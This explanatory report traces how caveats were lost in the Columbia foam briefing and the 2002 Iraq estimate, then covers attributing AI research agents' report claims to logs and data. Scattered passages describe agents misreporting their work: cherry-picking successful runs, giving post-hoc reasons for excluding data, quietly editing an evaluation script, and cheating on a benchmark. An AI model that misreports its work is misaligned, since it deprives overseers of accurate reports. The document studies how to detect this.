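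Experts in one area can still be beginners in another. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment knew Python but were beginners with Trio, and a senior researcher is in the same position whenever an agent picks a library she hasn't used. Anthropic makes a similar distinction to reconcile the experiment with its earlier estimate that AI can cut the time for some tasks by 80%. That estimate was for tasks people already had the skills to do, and AI might speed up such work while slowing down the learning of new skills.

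The studies also cover short time spans. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz within minutes of the task, and Anthropic says it is an open question whether the scores predict longer-term skill. The gap could shrink if people who coded by hand forget most of what they learned, or if people who used AI catch up the next time they need the library. It could also widen, because understanding one library makes the next one easier to learn. The one-week follow-up by Contractor and Reyes is encouraging, but a week is short compared with a research project, and *The calculator analogy* notes that longitudinal studies of language models in education don't exist yet.

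*When the Scaffold Stays On* uses field data to study how people practise over a longer period. Practice style changed between cohorts in a way that is consistent with practising with AI. The evidence counts against the explanations that the change only reflects existing differences in skill or that it comes from established users taking up AI. By the paper's own account, however, it doesn't show that AI caused the difference.

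A research team can directly test how well it understands an agent's code. Before approving the code, the researcher responsible could write down what she expects to happen if, say, the learning rate doubles or one dataset is missing, and then run the code under those conditions. If she is wrong, either she has misunderstood the code or it doesn't do what the agent said. Both are worth finding out before the next experiment builds on the code, and testing a couple of predictions takes far less time than reading the whole diff.

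## Briefings that lost their caveats: Columbia and Iraq

People made large decisions from other people's summaries long before AI wrote any. In January 2003, NASA managers concluded that a piece of foam hadn't dangerously damaged the space shuttle Columbia. In October 2002, the US Congress authorised force against Iraq after reading about weapons that turned out not to exist. Both decisions ended so badly that official inquiries published much of the paperwork behind them, in enough detail to show at which step some of the caveats disappeared.

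### The damage estimate

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February 2003, hot gas flowed into the wing through the hole. Columbia broke up and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs the days between launch and re-entry.

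Boeing engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a program that predicts how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Crater had been checked against tests with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. It predicted more damage than those tests produced, so engineers called the program conservative. One estimate of the foam's size was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the volume of the largest test piece. The Board's later estimate was 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times.

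Crater predicted that the foam would go deeper than the tile was thick, which would expose the aluminium underneath to extreme heat. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overpredicted damage in the small tests and didn't account for the tile's stronger lower layer. But they had no tests showing that it would also overpredict for a piece this large. The analyst who ran the program had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here.

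### The Boeing slide

One slide in the engineers' presentation explained why they expected less damage than Crater predicted. These are its main points from top to bottom.

| Place on the slide | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" |
| Upper part | Crater overpredicted penetration of the tile coating |
| Middle | Foam can get through the coating if it is heavy and fast enough, and can then do significant damage |
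| Second-last point | "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database" |
| Last point | "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test" |

Tufte, an expert on presenting information, went through the slide line by line in *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint*. He counted eleven short sentences at six levels of importance, with the most important fact at the bottom. He noted that "conservatism" described the choice of model, not the likely damage. He suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

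The last line undermines the title, but to see that, readers had to know that "ramp" meant the foam and then divide 1,920 by 3. A checker that compared each line with the test data would probably have approved most of the slide, because the slide's main fault was a salience error. The slide also omitted Crater's prediction for this piece of foam.

In *Professional Issues Assessment 3*, Wadler (2013) asked students to rewrite the slide so that a reader could judge the threat accurately. One possible version is "Crater predicts that the foam went through the tile. We think it overpredicts, but we have never tested it on a piece even a hundredth of this size."

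### From forty minutes to three

The engineers presented their findings to the Mission Evaluation Room, the flight's engineering support group, at 7:00 on 24 January. They had already shortened the briefing to fit the schedule, but it still took 40 minutes. They stressed that they didn't know exactly where the foam had hit and that they had used Crater far outside its tested range.

An hour later the group's manager, Don McCormack, summarized the briefing for the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. He had about three minutes and didn't show the slides. In a passage that Tufte quotes, the Board concluded that his summary left out the briefing's uncertainties and assumptions.

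The transcript shows that McCormack did give the managers some caveats. He told them that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, where it hit and at what angle, and that the engineers had one more case to run. But he didn't pass on the warning about Crater's limits. Instead, he described the program as the engineers' "official evaluation tool", which amounted to a recommendation.

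The wording became firmer over the next few minutes, and the official minutes then left the subject out.

| Step | Wording |
|---|---|
| McCormack's report | The analysis "does not indicate that there is potential for a burn-through" |
| Reply by Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting | "No burn through, means no catastrophic damage" |
| Ham's closing summary | "no safety of flight kind of issue" |
| Log entry at 8:59 | "there appears to be no safety of flight issue" |
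| Official minutes | No mention of the foam |

McCormack had reported that an analysis showed no sign of a burn-through, and Ham restated this as "no burn-through". The log entry contained the word "appears", which restored some doubt, but it omitted the reason for that doubt. Two days later Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the analysis, wrote that Ham had probably come away thinking the work was finished. McCormack corrected that impression at the next meeting, but this changed nothing because the engineers had by then run the last case and again found no safety problem.

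### How much the slide mattered

The slide became famous, but some people thought Tufte made too much of it. In Design Observer's *Edward Tufte* (2003), William Drenttel argued that PowerPoint was probably not a major cause, because many people at NASA and Boeing recognised the danger but NASA's culture led others to ignore them. A reader in the discussion on Tufte's website, *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science* (2005), objected that unclear thinking was the real problem and that a long written report can hide its conclusions just as well.

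The evidence largely supports them. The night before the briefing, a flight director had already emailed the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". Ham had asked about NASA's reasons for continuing to fly after an earlier foam strike, and privately called them "lousy". Rejecting those reasons would have forced NASA to delay the next launch, putting pressure on the space station's schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that management's belief that foam was harmless and the need to keep on schedule outweighed the engineers' concerns.

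Engineers and other staff asked three times for organizations outside NASA to photograph the wing, but they never got any photographs. The analysis team considered adding a slide about the request to its presentation, then dropped the idea. Managers wanted proof that the shuttle was in danger before they would seek photographs, even though the photographs might have provided that proof.

A better slide might also have come too late. The Board found that another shuttle could conceivably have rescued the crew if managers had established the damage before the seventh day of the flight, but the briefing took place on the ninth. The slide was also about tiles, whereas the foam had broken a carbon panel on the wing's front edge. The engineers had judged foam too light to penetrate those panels, based on results from a similar program that other engineers had calibrated with ice. An accurate title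 about the tiles would have strengthened the case for photographs, but it wouldn't have shown anyone where the hole was.

In later comments published with *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports*, Tufte attributed much of the risk in both shuttle disasters to poor analysis and decisions on the ground, not just to the software. The slide most likely reinforced what managers already believed. The engineers had concluded that their analysis showed no safety problem, so the summaries reported their conclusion correctly but left out the reasons to doubt it.

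### The Iraq estimate and the white paper

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons was about 90 pages long and opened with a few pages of key judgments. The agencies prepared it in about three weeks, at the request of senators. A few days later, the CIA released a 25-page public white paper on the same subject, and Congress voted on the use of force against Iraq the following week.

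In its July 2004 report on prewar intelligence about Iraq, the Senate Intelligence Committee compared the classified estimate with the white paper. These are some of the differences.

| Subject | Key judgments of the estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes in general | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Gaps in knowledge | "We lack specific information on many key aspects" | No such statement |
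| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, but "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | Names the Energy Department as disagreeing that they were for a nuclear programme | Says that "some" specialists disagree |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence doubts that their main purpose is to deliver chemical or biological weapons | No disagreement mentioned |
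| Biological weapons | Iraq could deliver them by several means | Adds "including potentially against the US Homeland" |

The last row shows an addition, and the Senate committee found that it conveyed a greater threat to the United States than the estimate did. The committee also concluded that removing the caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public, who couldn't read the original.

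Some of the other edits could pass for matters of style. Deleting "We judge that" removed the signal that readers were reading an opinion. Another edit turned the estimate's judgment that the agencies were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts into a flat statement that Baghdad "hides large portions" of them. This replaced a description mainly of how little the agencies knew with an assertion that there was more to find.

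A summary can mention a disagreement but leave out what makes it important, as the white paper did with the thousands of aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought they were probably for something else, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. Readers of the white paper knew that "some" specialists disagreed, but could not tell that these included the people who knew most about centrifuges.

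Secrecy explains part of the difference, since a public paper can't contain everything in a classified one. Officials had also begun drafting the white paper months before the estimate, so it wasn't simply a shortened version. But neither point explains well why the white paper included the claim about drones and left out the Air Force's doubts about it.

### Readers of the estimate and the daily briefs

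Even the full estimate made some caveats hard to find. The State Department's bureau called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but according to the Senate committee, that comment appeared in a box about the aluminium tubes, about 60 pages from the passage on uranium. The *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the summary, though some later counts were higher.

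The most senior officials also received short daily intelligence reports. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb judged these reports even more misleading than the estimate. It criticised their "attention-grabbing headlines and drumbeat of repetition", which gave the impression that many sources agreed when there were very few. In some cases, officials received a report of a weapons programme but not the later information that cast doubt on it.

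A short document can include dissents. President Bush also received a one-page summary of the estimate. Murray Waas reported in *National Journal* in 2006 that it mentioned the disagreement over the tubes and named both departments. The white paper was 25 pages long, so it had room to name them too.

### Errors the summaries inherited

After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. Most of the error was already in the estimate, because its analysts had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. No agency formally dissented from that judgement. Someone who read all 90 pages would have had more reason to doubt the claims about nuclear weapons and drones, but would still have been wrong about chemical and biological weapons.

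The commission traced the claim about mobile biological laboratories almost entirely to one informant, known as Curveball, who had made it up. He spoke to German intelligence, and American analysts worked from reports of what he had said. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated nearly a hundred of these reports. Because they all came from one man, they were no more independent than a hundred summaries of one log, though they could easily look like a large body of evidence.

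The judgment about chemical weapons relied on a chain of inferences. According to the commission, analysts saw tanker trucks at suspected sites and associated that type of truck with chemical weapons. They inferred that Iraq was moving such weapons and had therefore started producing them again. They also took an increase in the number of satellite photographs of the sites as a sign of increased activity.

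The Senate committee called this kind of reasoning *layering*, meaning that analysts built new judgments on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. Suppose, hypothetically, that a conclusion depends on three inferences, each with an 80% chance of being right if the previous ones are. The conclusion then has only about a 51% chance of being right (0.8³), but an analyst who treats the first two inferences as established will report 80%.

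A more faithful summary won't fix an error like this. If an AI agent wrongly concludes that a bug caused a crash and records that in its log, a faithful summary of the log will repeat the mistake. To find the mistake, someone has to check the evidence behind the log entry.

### How doubts turned into confidence

Both sets of documents put a firm claim first and the evidence against it much later. The estimate at least had a note on its first page directing readers to the State Department bureau's different view at the end of the key judgments, but the Boeing slide had no such pointer. A researcher could ask an agent to put the decisive limit in the same sentence as the result, which can take as few as three extra words, as in "Accuracy rose by 3 points, in one run."

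Repetition also increased confidence at NASA. Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert, had told Ham in her office that the foam wasn't dangerous, and he said so again at the meeting on 24 January. She recognised it as the same opinion, but hearing it again still helped to close the discussion. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes this happening more slowly as well, with NASA repeating the same conclusions about foam from flight to flight until foam no longer seemed to be a problem. A research team could make the same mistake if a result from one run appeared in a report, a weekly digest and a planning document, and people counted the three mentions as three confirmations.

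Lack of time mattered at almost every step, but Ham didn't need to read the whole analysis. She could have asked how large the pieces in the tests had been, and someone could have answered in a few seconds. According to the Board, nobody at the meeting asked a technical question. Omission neglect may be part of the reason, since McCormack's summary contained nothing to prompt a question about the size of the pieces.

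### How far the comparison with AI goes

These cases show that summaries can lose caveats even when capable people have a lot at stake. They can't show how often this happens, because people study them for their disastrous outcomes, and a lost caveat doesn't lead to a public inquiry when the decision turns out well. The experiments on chains of summaries are a better guide to how much information models lose, though they didn't use research reports.

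Motive is the most obvious difference. NASA's managers had a launch schedule to protect, and its engineers told investigators they feared ridicule for raising contrary views. On Iraq, the Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments, though some Democratic members disagreed. The commission reached a similar conclusion but said the climate hadn't encouraged scepticism. An AI model has no career at stake, but training that rewards pleasing reports could have a similar effect.

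Accountability is weaker for AI. Investigators could question McCormack and Ham about what they said and why, and both had reputations to lose. A model has nothing comparable at stake, so responsibility falls on the people who chose to rely on it. However, an agent's log is a more complete record than any meeting transcript, so it should be easier to establish where a caveat disappeared.

AI researchers also have better access to the evidence. The public couldn't read the Iraq estimate, American analysts depended on German accounts of Curveball's claims, and the launch images of the foam strike didn't clearly show the damage to Columbia's wing. A researcher who doubts an agent's report can usually read the log or repeat the experiment.

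The researcher can also question the agent immediately, without going through a chain of command. The engineers who briefed McCormack remembered their doubts and could have explained them to Ham. An agent in a new session, however, may have only its notes, so she should ask one that can still read the full log.

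## Linking claims back to code, logs and data

A researcher who doubts an agent's report can open the log, but it may run to millions of tokens, and she may not know where to look. *Attribution* links each claim to the exact part of the source record said to support it. With good links, she can check a claim without searching the whole log.

### From a report to a set of links

Attribution takes four steps:

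1. Split the report into separate claims, as the claim-by-claim measures described earlier do.
2. Attach each claim to a line of the diff, a log entry, a data file or a command that anyone can rerun.
3. Check whether the attached evidence supports the claim.
4. Show the reader which claims failed the check.

Suppose the report on the invented training experiment reads, "The method raises accuracy from 71% to 74%. It improves accuracy on language tasks." A program could split this into four claims.

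| Claim | Attached evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy was 71% without the method | File with five baseline scores, and a command that averages them | Supported |
| Average accuracy was 74% with the method | File with five new scores, and the same command | Supported |
| The method raises accuracy in general | The same two files | Unsupported: one run, one seed |
| The method improves accuracy on language tasks | The same two files | Unsupported: five datasets, two of which got worse |

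The researcher would see flags on the third and fourth claims. The agent could change the third to "raised average accuracy in one run" and drop the fourth.

The first two claims need a command because the log may not contain an average over five datasets. Even if the agent had logged "average: 74%", that line would be weaker evidence than the scores, since it is just an earlier claim by the same agent.

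The third step needs rules about what counts as evidence. Human annotators for *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) were told that an agent's plan to do something doesn't establish that the agent did it. Without that rule, a checker could accept the log entry "Now I'll run the full test suite" as support for the claim "All tests pass".

### Citation recall and citation precision

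Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced a benchmark called ALCE and two measures that researchers still use:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their citations, taken together, support}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that help to support a claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

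A claim without a citation counts against recall. A citation counts against precision if its claim lacks full support or if the citation is irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the claim on its own and the claim's other citations are enough without it.

The names are confusing, because citation recall is closer to precision and isn't a kind of coverage. In the section on measurement, precision meant the share of a summary's claims that the source supports.

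Suppose each of the four claims in the table cites its results files as a single source, and the first also cites a settings file that adds no support. The citations support two of the four claims, so citation recall is 50%. Two of the five citations help to support a claim, so citation precision is 40%.

In 2023, Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT five retrieved passages for each question in one of ALCE's three question sets. It scored 73.6% for citation recall and 72.5% for citation precision. When it instead answered from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, the answers were almost as correct, but both citation scores fell to 26.7%.

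"Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations" shows that a system can get nearly perfect citation scores by returning a retrieved passage as its answer and citing that passage. The paper's benchmark, ALCE, therefore also measures whether the answer is fluent and correct. An agent could similarly score well on citations by filling its report with quotations from its log.

### How well research agents cite

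*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading open-source systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. In each system, several agents search and pass their notes to an *orchestrator*, which assembles the report. The table gives results for 20 research questions.

| System | Citation recall | Share of errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
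| AI-Q | 58.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

Most of the errors in the first two systems were faulty or missing citations, so the claims themselves may still have been true. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the source documents, so a reader who followed the link would reach another AI summary. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small model, often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

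The researchers traced errors by comparing each agent's output with the text that agent had received. Agents that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sampled outputs. The AI-Q agent that combined several documents into notes made mistakes in 71% of its sentences. AI-Q's orchestrator had a lower rate, 31%, but introduced 85% of the errors that reached the final report.

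On a larger set of 50 questions, giving the AI-Q orchestrator the original snippets instead of the notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling it not to use uncited information raised recall by about as much. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so the recall gains could be partly chance. A model judged the citations, and its judgments matched people's on 76% of 50 sentences.

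A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 models. For the 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

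More searching made the citations worse. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scoring may exaggerate this decline because the program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which would penalize a model that wrote longer passages.

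Other published scores look much better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites earlier results on the benchmark that Hirsch and colleagues drew their questions from. Citation accuracy in those results ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Citation accuracy measures whether a cited page supports its claim, whereas citation recall also counts uncited claims as failures.

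All of these tests used web pages. Claims about an experiment may be easier to check, because a reader can often rerun a command. But a log contains fewer explicit conclusions than a web page, so more claims will depend on inference.

### Support and origin

A citation can support a claim without showing where the claim came from. A model may write that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, then look for a document that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this *post-rationalization*. Under the paper's criteria, a citation shows a claim's origin only if the model had the document, the document supports the claim, and the document causally affected what the model wrote.

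They tested Command R+, a model built to give cited answers. After it answered a question, they took a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to another document and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it in:

- 12% of cases if the document was a random one
- 57% if the document was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before
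- 55% if the model had previously cited the document for something else

The paper's abstract summarizes this result too broadly, as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The 57% is how often the model cited a relevant document that the researchers had altered, and the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalized could be quite different. The researchers also tested only one model and did not examine its internal workings. The experiment is decent evidence that post-rationalization happens, but not of how often it happens.

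A good citation score also doesn't show which sources a model used to write its answer. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a small separate model added citations to answers that Llama 3.1 70B had already written. Its citations scored 59.8 for recall and precision combined, almost the same as the 59.7 for Llama's own citations.

If the researcher wants to know whether average accuracy reached 74%, she only needs evidence that supports the claim. The claim's origin matters more when she asks why the agent did something. Suppose the agent excluded the second run because its early results looked bad, then found a disk warning in the log and cited that as the reason. The explanation would be false even though the log does contain the warning. For numbers, a team can make sure of the origin by having a script, rather than the agent, copy them from the results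 file into the report.

### Links into transcripts and notebooks

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, answers users' questions about collections of transcripts of agents' runs. It writes a report that, according to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, cites every run behind each claim.

Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes how users can also inspect the analysis itself. A *query step* selects or counts runs with ordinary database code. A *reading step* has a language model read the selected transcripts and cite the passages behind its conclusions. The user can review each step before it runs and its results afterwards. Transluce reports that it found cases of cheating on a software benchmark this way in about 15 minutes.

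Claims are harder to trace to their sources when a model works from summaries instead of the original material. Transluce warns that a step can cite only what it received directly, not the items that earlier steps cited. In an example script in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, one model summarizes the mistakes in each of 100 transcripts in a sentence or two, and another sorts the summaries into groups. The second model can cite the summaries but not the transcripts, so a reader who wants the original passage has to trace the summary back to its transcript.

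These descriptions of Docent come from its developer. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an outside test, used the tool on 1,634 transcripts to find behaviour such as taking shortcuts and ignoring instructions. The researchers then read a sample of the flagged logs to check the flags. Reading only flagged logs can't show how much the tool missed. Log analysis also helped them discover that one agent's instructions contained examples from the benchmark it was taking, so they threw out its results.

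Kosmos, a research system from the company Edison Scientific, links every statement in its reports to a paper or to a notebook containing the code and its output. For the paper *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), outside scientists checked 102 statements from three reports and found 79.4% accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements from data analysis and 82.1% for those from the literature, but only 57.9% for those that combined the two. Judging from the percentages, this last group had just 19 statements.

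The scientists didn't see the cited code or papers, so the test measured whether the statements were true, not whether the links supported them. Still, it shows that a report can have a link for every statement and get a fifth of them wrong. A single link is also least likely to settle the weakest statements, because each part of such a statement can have good evidence while the combination has none.

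A link to a calculation also doesn't show whether the result is unusual. *When AI Does Science* (2025), a separate evaluation of Kosmos in radiation biology, compared the system's findings with results for random genes. One of three hypotheses led to a gene that stood out, but the overall results were mixed.

### Whether readers open the links

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own through a special website. Some saw answers without citations, and others saw answers with one or five. The citations were either search results for the text of the answer or random links taken from other people's questions.

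The website added the links after ChatGPT had written its answer, so they couldn't have made the answer more accurate. People still trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though random links increased trust less than relevant ones did. People didn't trust answers with five citations any more than answers with one.

People checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. That figure probably overstates how often they read a source, because moving the mouse over a citation to see the web address counted as a check. Answers that people checked got lower trust ratings, but it isn't clear whether the lower trust led to the checking or resulted from it.

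Adding links without checking them could make a bad report more persuasive. A researcher deciding whether to build on an experiment has more reason to check than someone paid two dollars to ask a chatbot questions, but that may not be enough. The physicians described earlier had professional reasons to be careful, and they too kept their own correct answer much less often when the model's wrong answer came with a citation.

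Showing the result of the check beside each claim would help readers who don't open links. A label such as "unsupported" is quick to read and gives them a reason to look at that claim. A "supported" label carries some risk of automation bias, because readers may trust it even when the automated checker is wrong.

### What links can't reveal

If the agent removes the two unsupported claims and the useless settings file, its report reads, "In one run, average accuracy rose from 71% to 74%." Citation recall and precision are now both 100%. The report is better, but it still omits the crashed run, so there is no claim about that run to attach a link to.

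Citations can improve while coverage stays the same. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports a test of a small research agent in which one change raised the share of cited claims with real support from 45% to 58%, but the agent's score for trustworthy coverage stayed at about 22%.

An agent can also mislead when all its links are sound. Transluce warns that coding agents may pick convenient examples and build a misleading story from them, and that the final output won't show that they did this. For example, ten links to successful runs don't show how many other runs failed.

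Links can reveal what a summary omits if the missing information is close to the cited evidence. A link that opens the whole table of results would show the researcher the two datasets where results got worse, while a link to the average alone would not. It makes sense for a link to point to a precise place and also show what surrounds it. Even then, the researcher wouldn't see a crash recorded in another file.

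### Required fields, run lists and random reading

A team can turn the reader's checklist suggested earlier into required fields for the agent to fill in, and add one for excluded data or runs, with reasons. If some runs failed and the agent writes "Failed runs: none", the omission becomes a false claim, which a checker can compare with the log. This helps because models in the medical-notes experiment were much better at finding false claims than omissions. The fields take little effort to add, but they cover only the problems that someone thought to list.

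Software can list runs without relying on the agent's account. The program that launches experiments can record each one as it starts, before anyone knows the result, and include the list with the report. Docent's query steps can produce similar lists and counts from stored runs.

A query can leave out runs. One example in Transluce's documentation counts total and completed runs, but only those whose records name an environment, so a run that crashed before recording that label would not be counted. Another example lists only completed runs. A run list will also miss anything the agent starts outside the normal launcher. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) identifies missing context as the most common obstacle to log analysis and recommends first confirming that the logs are complete.

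Reading raw records at random is slower, but it can turn up problems that nobody put in a field or a query, such as an evaluation script that the agent quietly changed. If a share $q$ of logs contains a serious problem missing from the report, and the reader recognises it when she sees it, the probability of finding at least one in $n$ random logs is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 5%, reading five logs a week gives a 23% chance of finding at least one in a given week and about a 95% chance over twelve weeks, or 60 logs.

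To compare checking times, suppose a team receives 100 reports a week with ten claims each. The annotators in the study by Hirsch and colleagues took about ten minutes to check a sentence, and the table uses that figure for each claim. Good links should make checking faster. The second row assumes that 5% of claims are unsupported and that the checker makes mistakes as often as Hobbs and Hinson's system, described earlier. The times for reading fields and logs are guesses.

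| Method | Human time per week | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| People check every claim | 167 hours | Unsupported claims |
| A model checks every claim and people check its flags | 35 hours | About three quarters of unsupported claims |
| People read the required fields, at 30 seconds a report | 50 minutes | Listed problems that the agent admits |
| Software compares its run list with the reports | Setup, then only the mismatches | Runs that the reports don't mention |
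| People read five random logs, at an hour each | 5 hours | Almost any kind of problem, but in only 5% of reports |

The run list and the required fields seem to give the most benefit for the effort, and they work well together because people can use the list to catch a false entry in the "failed runs" field. Using both would leave people more time to check claims that affect a decision.

Reading a random sample of logs helps the team estimate how often reports leave out something important, and so how far to trust the reports it hasn't checked. It is a poor way to protect any single decision, because the log that matters will probably not be in the sample. Before an expensive training run, the researcher should read the log of the experiment she plans to build on, starting with any runs that appear on the software's list but not in the report.
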